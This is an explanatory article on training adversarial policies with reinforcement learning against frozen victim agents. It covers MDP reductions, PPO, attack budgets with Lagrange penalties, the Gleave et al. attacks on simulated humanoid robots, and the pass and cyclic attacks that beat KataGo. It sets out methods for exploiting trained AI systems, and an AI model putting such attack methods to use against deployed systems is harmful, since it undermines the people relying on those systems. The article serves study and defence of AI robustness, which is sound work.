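# Training attackers with reinforcement learning and regularisation against a fixed victim policy

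## The attack as a reinforcement learning problem

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make decisions by acting, receiving a numerical score for the result, and adjusting itself to score higher. The method has been used to play Go and StarCraft, make simulated robots walk, and shape the answers of language models. It can also produce an attacker. Researchers take a trained decision-making system, the victim, stop it from learning further, and train a second system whose score rises when the victim fails. Some of these attackers win in ways that no ordinary opponent would try, so developers can also use the method to find a system's weak points before somebody else does.

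A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. It is usually a neural network that turns what the system observes into an action or into probabilities over the possible actions. After each action, the environment gives a *reward*, which is a single number. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as one game, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in it. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a little below 1. Learning means changing the network's weights to increase the expected return.

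The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. Its central assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Real agents often see only part of the state, so *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, uses a "partially observable" MDP as its general framework.

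### From two players to one

When two agents act in one environment, the next state depends on both of their actions, so the model is a Markov game rather than an MDP. The game has a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$ and an attacker reward $r(s, a, b)$, where $a$ is the attacker's action and $b$ is the victim's. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. While both agents learn, the attacker's problem keeps changing, so an attack that worked earlier may stop working.

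Freezing the victim removes the difficulty, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, pointed out when they trained attackers against simulated robots. In state $s$ the attacker chooses $a$. The victim chooses $b$ with probability $\pi_v(b \mid s)$, and these probabilities no longer change. Averaging over the victim's possible actions gives

$$P_\alpha(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_v(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

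$$r_\alpha(s, a) = \sum_b \pi_v(b \mid s)\, r(s, a, b)$$

The left-hand sides depend only on the state and the attacker's own action, so they define an ordinary one-player MDP in which the victim is part of the environment. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) writes out the first of these sums. Gleave and colleagues instead sample the victim's action from its policy at each step, which is equivalent on average.

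The same step works with any number of players. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) applies it to Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. Once six players have fixed policies, the seventh faces an MDP. An attacker trained this way scored at least 42 per cent against a network that imitated the paper's own agent, where an even share would be about 14 per cent. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) proves a version of the result for games in which each side has only partial observations.

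The best possible policy in the attacker's MDP is the *best response* to the victim, and the amount by which it wins is the victim's *exploitability*.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose a fixed victim plays rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each. The attacker scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The game has a single state, so the victim's probabilities affect only the reward function. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it averages 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a round. Rock averages 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and scissors 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. The attacker's best response is always to play paper, since mixing in either other move lowers the average. Over 1,000 rounds, its expected lead is 100 points with a standard deviation of about 26, so it almost never loses a match that long.

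The attacker has learned only one fact about one victim, though, and has acquired no general skill. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) ran fixed strategies against 43 programs, most of them from old tournaments, in matches of 1,000 rounds. Always playing paper lost an average of 614 points a match, and lost 999 of a possible 1,000 against its worst opponent.

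Against a uniformly random victim, every action has an expected reward of 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so training cannot improve the attacker's expected result. In Lanctot and colleagues' tournament data, the most successful opponent beat the random player by 1.2 points in 1,000 rounds, a margin explained by chance. But the random player also gains nothing on average against any opponent, even one that always plays rock.

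Exploitability and strength are different quantities, and confusing them makes results about attackers easy to misread. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compares a strong chess program that has one losing line with a program that resigns every game. A perfect attacker beats both every time, so they are equally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues suggest also considering how much training the attacker needed.

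### Learning by trial

In a small game, an attacker that knew the rules and the victim's action probabilities could compute the best response directly. Usually it knows neither the victim's weights nor its probabilities. As Gleave and colleagues note, even complete knowledge of the game would not give the attacker $P_\alpha$, which also depends on the victim's policy. The attacker therefore has to play against the victim and observe the results.

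Even in rock-paper-scissors, the attacker needs many rounds to detect the average edge of 0.1 it gets from playing paper. After 100 rounds, the standard error of its average score is about 0.08, nearly as large as the edge. After 10,000 rounds, it is 0.008. In a simulated robot contest, states almost never repeat, so the attacker can't rely on a separate tally for each one. It needs a network that generalises from one situation to similar ones.

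The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017). It works in cycles. First the current attacker plays against the frozen victim, often in several copies of the simulator at once, while the program records states, actions and rewards. A second network estimates the return to expect from each state. The difference between what followed an action and what that network expected is the action's *advantage*, $\hat{A}_t$. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, by maximising

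$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. Once a good action has become 1.2 times as probable as before, pushing it further gains nothing in that cycle; for a bad action the same holds below 0.8. The algorithm can then make several passes over the same data without wrecking the policy, after which it discards the data and plays again. An attacker that starts rock-paper-scissors with a third on each move would have reason to raise paper to about 0.40 and cut scissors to about 0.27 in the first cycle, and further cycles would carry paper towards 1.

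Clipping made a large difference when Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82, while the version without clipping averaged −0.39 because it ended far worse than random on one task. Gleave and colleagues used the same $\epsilon$ of 0.2, with eight simulators, 16,384 steps per cycle and four passes over each batch.

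PPO is conventional here but not required. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) uses deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting probabilities directly, to train attackers against a frozen player of the bluffing game liar's poker. A compact network was enough because the frozen opponent made the problem stationary.

Whatever the algorithm, a trained attacker only approximates the best response, so its winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, and that bound can be loose. In a simplified two-player Texas hold'em, Timbers and colleagues knew the exact exploitability of some crude victims. Their learned attacker recovered 98.9 per cent of it against a player that acts at random, but only 69 per cent against one that always calls. A win therefore proves that the victim has a weakness, but a failure to win may only mean that the training didn't find one.

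### What the attacker can touch and see

An attacker's *threat model* is the set of assumptions about what it can change, observe and query. Most attacks on a frozen victim take one of three routes.

The attacker may be another participant in the environment, such as an opponent in a game, and affect what the victim sees only through its own actions. Gleave and colleagues compare this with pedestrians and other drivers around a self-driving car, who can change the camera image by moving but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. The attacker may instead falsify the victim's observations, for instance by adding a small error to each sensor reading. The problem still reduces to an MDP, with the false reading as the attacker's action. The attacker may also replace the victim's own actions, or those of one member of a team, at some or all steps. The victim's action probabilities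 then enter the transition function only at steps where the attacker does not replace its actions.

The survey by Wu and colleagues also covers attacks that corrupt the reward signal or alter the model itself. Both change the victim, either through its learning or directly, so they fall outside the setting of a frozen victim.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system they attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack *white-box* when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and *black-box* when the attacker has little or no knowledge of it, though they may be able to send queries and read the answers. *Gray-box* covers the range between. Researchers in reinforcement learning use these labels loosely. Gleave and colleagues allow unlimited sampling of the victim's actions but no view of its weights or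 internal activations, and call this black-box. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) gives its attacker much the same access, letting it train against a fixed victim without inspecting the weights, but calls this grey-box. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a black-box attacker has no access to the victim's policy at all. It can only practise in the unattacked environment, so it trains a substitute policy there.

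The number of moves the attacker gets to observe seems more informative. According to NIST, an attacker who can only query an image classifier or similar model typically needs fewer than 1,000 queries to fool it. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million time steps. No attacker would get 20 million moves against a working car, so an attack of this kind realistically requires a copy of the victim or a simulator that contains one.

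### Budgets, penalties and the multiplier between them

An unconstrained attacker tends to attack constantly and crudely, which makes it easy to notice and may reveal little about the victim's subtler weaknesses. An *attack budget* is a hard limit on the attacker. When the attacker falsifies observations, the budget usually limits the size of each change. *CIVA* (2026), a paper on agents that act from images, describes an attacker that trains on the negative of the victim's reward. A projection step trims every perturbation, which guarantees that no input value changes by more than $\varepsilon$ at any step.

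Other limits apply to a total over an episode, such as the number of attacked steps. Let each attacked step have a cost of 1, and let $J_C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of an attacker's policy $\pi$ and $J(\pi)$ its expected return. The problem is to maximise $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi) \le d$, where $d$ is the limit.

A *regularisation term* moves the cost into the objective instead:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$$

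The attacker may attack any number of times, provided that each attack increases its reward by more than $\lambda$ times the penalty for that attack. In practice, the experimenter subtracts $\lambda$ times the penalty from the reward at each step and runs PPO as before. The choice of penalty determines the style of attack. Counting attacked steps makes attacks sparse, while measuring the distance from normal behaviour, often by KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another), makes them inconspicuous. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar states works the same way, except that it is added to the reward.

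A *Lagrange multiplier* connects the two forms. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general statement for constrained problems:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \left[ J(\pi) - \lambda \left( J_C(\pi) - d \right) \right]$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, so optimising the policy is exactly the penalised problem above. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating $\lambda$. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the cost exceeds $d$, lowers it when the cost is below $d$, and keeps it nonnegative.

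Suppose an attacker can strike at four moments in an episode, and the budget allows two strikes. The strikes would reduce the victim's score by 5, 3, 2 and 1 points, and each reduction is independent of the other strikes. With a penalty of $\lambda = 1.5$ points per strike, the attacker strikes three times, which exceeds the budget, so $\lambda$ rises. At $\lambda = 4$ it strikes once, so $\lambda$ falls. For any $\lambda$ between 2 and 3, it chooses the strikes worth 5 and 3 points, as it would under a hard limit of two strikes.

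Suppose the third moment is also worth 3. A penalty slightly below 3 per strike yields three strikes, and a penalty slightly above 3 yields one. The attacker is indifferent only when the penalty is exactly 3, and then a policy that strikes at random can average two. The method controls only the average number of strikes, so a single episode can still exceed the limit. If the limit must never be broken, the experimenter has to enforce it directly by switching the attacker off once it has used all its allowed strikes.

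With unlimited data, the alternating scheme reaches the best policy that respects the limit, according to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), because the constrained problem and its penalised version have the same optimal value. This guarantee applies to a single learner. According to *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025), the two values can differ when several agents cooperate, and the scheme may then miss the optimum or never converge. An attacker made up of several separately acting agents would have the same problem.

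Many experimenters pick one value of $\lambda$ by hand instead of adjusting it. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that good weights can be hard to find and that a penalty does not guarantee the limit will hold. Schulman and colleagues had the same difficulty with a variant of PPO that penalises the distance between the old and new policies. No single weight suited all problems, or even all stages of one problem, so they doubled the weight when the policy moved more than 1.5 times the target distance and halved it when the policy moved less than the target divided by 1.5.

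### When the victim does not stay fixed

Gleave and colleagues justify the fixed victim by noting that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. Both they and Bui and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example. The assumption looks reasonable for systems like these.

A victim with frozen weights can still behave in complex ways. The sums above use $\pi_v(b \mid s)$, which assumes that the victim responds only to the current state. A victim with memory also responds to the history, so the reduction holds only if the state includes that memory, which the attacker normally cannot see. Greenberg, the strongest program in the tournament data of Lanctot and colleagues, never changes its code, but it reads the whole record of a match and adapts to its opponent. No other program in the collection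 beat it by more than 3.65 points in 1,000 rounds. An attacker that treated the last ten rounds as its state would face about 3.5 billion possible states.

Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) prove in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* that, in some games, an attacker facing a fixed victim with memory falls short of the best memoryless reply for a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length. A similar result holds when the victim has no memory but picks its policy at random from a small set before each episode. These games are worst cases built for the proof. Most of the robot victims that Gleave and colleagues attacked had recurrent networks, which carry memory, and plain PPO still beat several of them.

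The owner can also retrain the victim. Gleave and colleagues did this in one of their games, using the attacker as a training partner, and that attacker's win rate fell from 87 per cent to around 10 per cent. They then froze the retrained victim and trained a new attacker against it, which won at least as often as the first had against the original victim.

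## Opponents that defeat humanoid robots in simulated games

Gleave and colleagues were the first to train an attacker by reinforcement learning against a fixed victim in a shared environment. They released the study in 2019 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2020. The few earlier attacks on reinforcement learning systems had added small errors to the images the systems received. The new attackers could only move their own simulated bodies, but they beat most of their victims. In two of the four games, they won without ever standing up.

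### The games and the victims

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) built the games in the MuJoCo physics simulator to study how much skill robots can acquire from competition, and described them in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. Gleave and colleagues report on four of these games. Three use a humanoid body with 17 powered joints, and one uses a four-legged "ant" with eight.

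| Game | Attacker's role | How the attacker wins | Number of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Blocker | The runner fails to reach the finish line | 1 |
| Kick and Defend | Goalkeeper | The kicker fails to score, and the keeper stays in its area | 3 |
| Sumo Humans | Wrestler | The attacker is still standing after the victim has fallen | 3 |
| Sumo Ants | Wrestler | As in Sumo Humans | 4 |

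Each robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The attack depends on the opponent's joint positions, because the attacker sets some of the inputs to the victim's network by arranging its own limbs. It sets 24 inputs with a humanoid body and 15 with an ant body.

The victims had learned by self-play, in which two robots train together, each trying to beat the other. Bansal and colleagues found that if a robot always faced the newest version of its opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered, so they drew opponents at random from older versions. They also gave small rewards for standing and moving, which they phased out over roughly the first tenth of training. The victims trained for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps, always against opponents that were trying to win, so one might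 expect them to be hard to exploit. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Gleave said that the team attacked these ready-made networks so that nobody could blame the results on the team having trained the victims poorly.

### Training the attacker

Each attacker started from random weights and trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train its victim. Its only reward came at the end of the episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave and colleagues trained five per victim from different random seeds and tested the best of the five over 1,000 episodes. Picking the best helps show how badly a victim can lose, but it overstates what a single training run will usually achieve.

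A reward that arrives only at the end is normally hard to learn from, because a robot that moves at random almost never wins. Bansal and colleagues had added their early rewards for this reason. Gleave told Filan that he had expected the attack to fail, but his co-author Michael Dennis kept trying. The choice of roles probably helped, because a blocker or goalkeeper wins whenever the victim fails and doesn't have to learn to run or touch the ball. A kicker would have to make the goalkeeper malfunction and also score. The team tried attacking as the kicker in early experiments, but the goalkeeper seemed to work better, so they concentrated on that.

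The attackers also played for slightly different rewards from the normal opponents they are compared with. Bansal and colleagues gave their blocker 1,000 points for stopping the runner if the blocker was still standing at the end, and nothing if it had fallen. Their goalkeeper earned bonuses for touching the ball and for staying upright. The attackers' rewards did not depend on any of this, so the comparison somewhat favours them.

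I don't think this excuses the victims, though.

In its own training, the runner lost 1,000 points whenever it failed to cross the line, regardless of the blocker's posture. In sumo, Bansal and colleagues scored a fall before any contact as a draw, and Gleave and colleagues changed this to a win for the wrestler still standing. However, the original rules already penalised each wrestler as much for a draw as for a defeat. The looser reward does not explain the attack either. Gleave told Filan that normal opponents did not improve when the team continued training them with the attack method.

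### Results by game

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker won 86 per cent of episodes, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. The attacker drops to the ground at the start and lies in contorted positions. The runner then falls over, although the attacker never touches it.

The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend behaves in much the same way. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (2020) describes a kicker that responds by dancing sideways, stamping its feet and waving one arm before it falls. In the match-up that Gleave and colleagues show in their slides, the adversarial goalkeeper won 93 per cent of episodes, compared with 80 per cent for a normal goalkeeper. The gain is smaller than in You Shall Not Pass, partly because this kicker already lost most episodes to the normal goalkeeper.

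In Sumo Humans, a wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring. It made no attempt to knock the victim down, but one victim fell in 88 per cent of episodes while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the attacker won only 62 and 45 per cent of episodes, less than the best normal opponents did. In Sumo Ants, the attack performed poorly against all four victims.

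Other researchers who re-ran the attack have found lower win rates. For example, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports 71 per cent for You Shall Not Pass. Later methods have outperformed the plain attack in the same games.

### Why lying down works

Unfamiliarity alone can't explain why the attacker beats its victims in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. Gleave and colleagues tested two other unfamiliar opponents, one that moves at random and one that applies no force to its joints and collapses. Both look broadly like the attacker to a human viewer, but they won less than 1 per cent of episodes in those two games. In Kick and Defend they won as often as 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so some of the attacker's wins there probably come from kickers that are unreliable against any unfamiliar goalkeeper.

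General clumsiness is also an unlikely explanation, at least for the wrestlers. Bansal and colleagues had exposed a humanoid trained in sumo to simulated wind, which it had never experienced. At the weakest force they report, the wrestler stayed up for an average of 372 of a possible 500 steps, while a robot trained only to walk averaged 179.

#### Blinding the victim

The attacker might also win by getting in the way. To check, Gleave and colleagues made a "masked" victim, which has the same network as the original but whose inputs for the opponent's position are fixed at values typical of the start of an episode. The masked victim can still bump into its opponent or trip over it, but it cannot react to what the opponent does. If the attacker were winning by obstruction, masking should not help the victim.

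In You Shall Not Pass it helped enormously. Gleave and colleagues give these win rates for the runner:

| | Against a normal blocker | Against the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Runner that sees its opponent | 52% | 14% |
| Masked runner | 22% | 99% |

The attacker is almost harmless to a runner that can't see it, even when it makes the same kinds of movements, so it must win by affecting what the runner observes. Extra information never hurts an ideal reasoner, who can ignore it, but the runner's network can't. Masking the opponent from the runner's observations is not a usable defence, because the runner then collides with normal blockers.

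The evidence that masking helps is weaker in the other games. Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend there, but *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* reproduced the benefit only in You Shall Not Pass, where the masked runner again won about 99 per cent of episodes. In the other games, its masked victims mostly played much worse. The replication attributes the difference to how the masked values were set. Inputs in those games include positions relative to the victim, so a constant value makes the opponent appear to move with the victim. According to the replication, the original code updated the masked value as the victim moved, whereas its own code held the value constant.

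#### No single scale of strength

The win rates in the table form a cycle. The attacker beats the normal runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker, which beats the masked runner, which beats the attacker. A game is *transitive* if its players can be ranked so that the higher-ranked player in any pairing tends to win. These games look as if they should be transitive, since professionals reliably beat amateurs in a sport like football.

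One link in the cycle is weak, because 52 per cent over 1,000 episodes is hard to distinguish from an even contest. The case against a single ranking does not depend on that link, however. Seeing the opponent raises the runner's win rate by 30 percentage points against one blocker and lowers it by 85 against another, so no single measure of a runner's skill could predict both results.

This matters for self-play because proofs that self-play converges generally assume transitivity or a similar property. Without transitivity, a robot can learn to beat its current opponent while getting worse against others. The victim and its training partner may then reach a *local equilibrium*, where neither gains from small changes to its strategy even though a very different strategy would win easily. The failed attempt to improve the normal opponents is consistent with this. An attacker that starts from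 random weights is not tied to either robot's habits. Filan suggested a related reason, which is that a copy of a player starts with the same blind spots as the original and so may be slow to discover them.

Non-transitivity is easy to produce, however. Gleave gave the example of a perfect player modified to resign whenever it recognises a particular opponent. That opponent beats a player that beats everyone else. Such a cycle proves that the player has a weakness, but is little evidence of how large the weakness is or how often opponents would find it by accident.

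#### Humanoids and ants

Image classifiers tend to be easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions, and Gleave and colleagues expected the same of robots. An attacker that controls more input values can produce more combinations that did not appear in the victim's training. They tested this in Sumo, where humanoids and ants have the same task. The attacker did much better with humanoids, where it controls 24 position values, than with ants, where it controls 15.

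The ant and the humanoid differ in stability as well as in the number of inputs. Gleave acknowledged to Filan that an ant has four legs and a low centre of mass and stays up with almost no effort, while a humanoid is always balancing. A confused ant may therefore be less likely to fall. Filan proposed a match between an ant attacker and a humanoid victim, which would help separate the effect of stability from that of the number of inputs.

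A later experiment in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* avoids the problem of balance. The attack failed in Simple Push, a game with very few dimensions in which one agent tries to work out which of two landmarks is the other's target. It succeeded after the researchers added a channel through which the agents could send each other one of 50 tokens, even though the tokens had no effect on the game's physics. In Laser Tag, another small game, the attack worked against some victims but not others. The number of dimensions does seem to matter, but an attacker needs fewer than the ant results implied.

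#### Inside the victim's network

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the *activations* of the victims' networks, which are the values a network computes between its input and its output. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against one normal opponent, then used it to calculate how probable the activations from games against other opponents were. Activations from games against the attacker were the least probable. In most games, a second normal opponent produced activations nearly as probable as new data from the first.

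This shows that the victim's network does not process the attacker like any ordinary opponent, but it does not explain why the victim loses. Activations produced by the random opponent were only slightly more probable than those produced by the attacker, yet the random opponent hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend. This overlap would also make it hard to detect attacks from the activations, and in Sumo Humans even unfamiliar normal opponents produced activations as improbable as the random opponent's.

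Nobody has established exactly how these attacks work. Gleave's best guess, in the interview, was that self-play teaches a victim to rely on cues that are useful but fragile. For example, a kicker might learn to step away from the side the goalkeeper leans towards. A goalkeeper that twists its limbs far beyond the usual range could then make the kicker step so far that it loses its balance.

### Retraining the runner

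Gleave and colleagues retrained the victim against its attacker in the game You Shall Not Pass, and tried two versions of this defence. A runner that trained only against the attacker learned to beat it but forgot how to play the normal blocker. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes the better version, in which the runner trained for 20 million steps and met the attacker in half the episodes and a normal blocker in the other half. This runner became better at playing the attacker but moderately worse against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 48 to 57 per cent.

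The team then trained a new attacker. It won 88 per cent of episodes against the retrained runner and 76 per cent against the original one, which it had never met in training. Unlike the earlier attacker, it lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner.

Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign of progress, because the runner no longer collapses just from seeing a strange opponent. That seems partly right, since tripping would also work on people and a designer could plausibly train against it. But retraining did not help the runner reach the line against an attacker that had time to adapt.

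A broader defence is to train the victim against many opponents at once. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* tried populations of 20 to 80 in Laser Tag and found that attackers could still outperform the victim, but generally needed more training before they first did so. In Simple Push, using more than two opponents brought no significant further benefit. Training with $n$ opponents takes $n + 1$ times as much computation as training the victim alone, since every opponent must also be trained.

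### A reward for winning only

The attacker's reward in these games depends only on the result, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0$ in the penalised objective $J(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$. This objective does not penalise the attacker for acting at every step or for behaving unlike a normal player, and it does both. Anyone watching can see that a goalkeeper writhing on the ground is behaving abnormally. The only real restraint on the attacker's style came from the rules of sumo, and in that game the attack was less bizarre and less effective.

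In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue that a reward for winning alone gives the attacker no guidance about the weaknesses of its particular victim. They use a language model to write more detailed rewards, with terms such as a bonus for destabilising the other wrestler. Their method changes only the attacker's reward and otherwise keeps the basic setup of Gleave and colleagues.

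The original evidence is also narrow. All the victims came from one family of games and had learned by self-play, and the attacker's movements translate almost directly into the victim's inputs, as Gleave and colleagues note in their slides. The victims were not especially strong either, and Gleave told Filan that it remained an open question whether the attack would work on a system such as AlphaGo, which had beaten top human players. He expected a neural network without search to be vulnerable even at that level, but thought a program that also searches several moves ahead would be much harder to beat, because the attacker would have to fool it even after it had examined the consequences of its mistake.

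## An attacker that beats superhuman Go programs

Gleave later helped test whether search protects a program from attackers, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker that loses to a novice but won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to outplay any human.

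In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and takes it off the board. Either player may pass. The game ends after two passes in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

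KataGo, created by David Wu, combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. At each of its own turns in the tree, in position $x$, it follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

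$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha\, \pi(c \mid x)\, \frac{\sqrt{S(x) - 1}}{1 + S(c)}$$

where $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average estimate over the positions examined after $c$, $\pi(c \mid x)$ is the network's probability for the move, $S$ counts the positions already examined in that branch, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves that the network recommends but the search has seldom tried. Each position added is a *visit*, and KataGo then usually plays the move with the most visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network alone plays like a weak professional and that KataGo is superhuman beyond about 128 visits per move.

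### Searching against a frozen opponent

A program that learns by playing itself can treat its opponent as a copy of itself, so its search uses its own network to predict the opponent's moves in the tree. An attacker that did this would prepare for sensible replies that the victim might never make.

Wang and colleagues changed that part of the search. At the victim's turns, the attacker's search samples from the frozen victim's network, choosing each move $b$ with probability $\pi_v(b \mid x)$. At its own turns it uses the formula above, but counts only the positions where it is to move or the game has ended. Unlike the attackers in the robot games, this one uses the victim's policy while planning as well as while playing. It never reads the network's weights, but it must be able to run the network on any position, which anyone with a copy of the program can do.

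Sampling the victim's moves from its network treats KataGo as if it didn't search. Running KataGo's own search at every victim turn in the tree is more accurate, but it multiplies the compute required by the victim's number of visits. That is impractical against a victim with thousands of visits, so the main results use sampling, even though it ignores the victim's search.

The attacker starts from random weights, and its network has 6 blocks of layers, while the victim's has 40. It learns only from its own turns. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves its search preferred, and its value estimate towards the result of the game. There is no penalty on the style of play.

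A new network would lose every game against a strong KataGo and learn little from a string of identical losses. KataGo's training code helps by also training the network to predict things like who will own each point, which it can learn from lost games. A *curriculum*, a sequence of ever stronger victims, helps more. The best attacker began against a very early version from KataGo's public archive that did not search, and moved to the next version whenever it won more than half its games. After eleven versions it reached the strongest. The victim's search then grew in steps, mostly by doubling, from 2 visits to 131,072, and for most of these steps the attacker had to win 75 per cent of games before moving on.

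This training took 2,223 days of computing on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip, or about 14 per cent of the compute that Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo. The attacker played less than 2 per cent as many training games as KataGo, but its share of compute was higher because most of the compute went to running the victim's search. A checkpoint saved at 7.6 per cent of KataGo's compute already won 94 per cent of games against a 4,096-visit victim.

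Timbers and colleagues had independently used a similar search and curriculum against a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and won 65 per cent of games when the copy used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimated that the copy's strength was between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman.

### The first attack and the scoring rule

Wang and colleagues trained their first attacker with only 20 days of computing, or 0.13 per cent of KataGo's total. The attacker takes one corner and scatters stones through the areas that KataGo controls. A human would call those stones dead, because KataGo could capture them at any time. KataGo passes without capturing them, the attacker passes too, and the game ends. The rules in use score the board almost as it stands, so the scattered stones stop KataGo's large area from counting, while the attacker's corner counts in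 full.

Against KataGo without search, this attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, KataGo predicted a win by 134 points on average, but it lost by 86.

Many readers objected that KataGo had lost on a technicality. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, and by that standard KataGo was far ahead, so perhaps it had learned to pass as a person would. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. The network receives the rules as an input, this rule set was at least as common in its training as any other, and the optional settings that make KataGo friendlier to human opponents were off.

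The reply is convincing on the point it addresses, but a little search was enough to stop this attacker. When KataGo used 8 visits, the attacker's win rate fell to 15 per cent, or to 88 per cent if the attacker modelled KataGo's search correctly. At 32 visits, it could not exploit KataGo at all. Even a script that played random moves near the edge of the board won 45 per cent of its games as White against the network alone.

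Wang and colleagues then blocked the attack with a rule that stops KataGo from passing until it has no legal moves left outside territory that is completely secure. The attacker lost every game against this patched version, which was nearly as strong as before in ordinary play. They then trained a new attacker from scratch against the patched version, and it found a weakness unrelated to passing or scoring.

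### Surrounding the surrounder

The second attack is called the cyclic attack because it makes KataGo build a ring of stones. The attacker first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds this group with a closed ring, which the attacker then slowly surrounds from the outside. KataGo could escape by capturing the small group inside or by breaking out, but it does neither before the attacker can capture the whole ring.

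In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90 per cent before move 10. The attacker set up the inner group at move 20 and began the encirclement around move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring in simple ways that a person who had played for a few months might have found. Typically, KataGo's estimate stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and drops only a move or so before the capture.

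Wu hypothesises that the network works out a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring the information could go round repeatedly, so the network would count the same liberties several times and judge the group to be very safe. To test whether the ring shape matters, Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and changed one or two stones to break the loop. The change made almost no difference to the score or the best moves, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This shows that the loop itself causes the network to misjudge positions, but it doesn't show that double counting is the reason.

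The attacker always used 600 visits per move. Its results against KataGo without the passing patch were:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With only 50 games, the last two figures could be off by more than 10 percentage points. KataGo also ran 1,024 searches in parallel to reach 10 million visits, which makes it somewhat weaker than if it had made the same number of visits in sequence. Even so, a move at that setting takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

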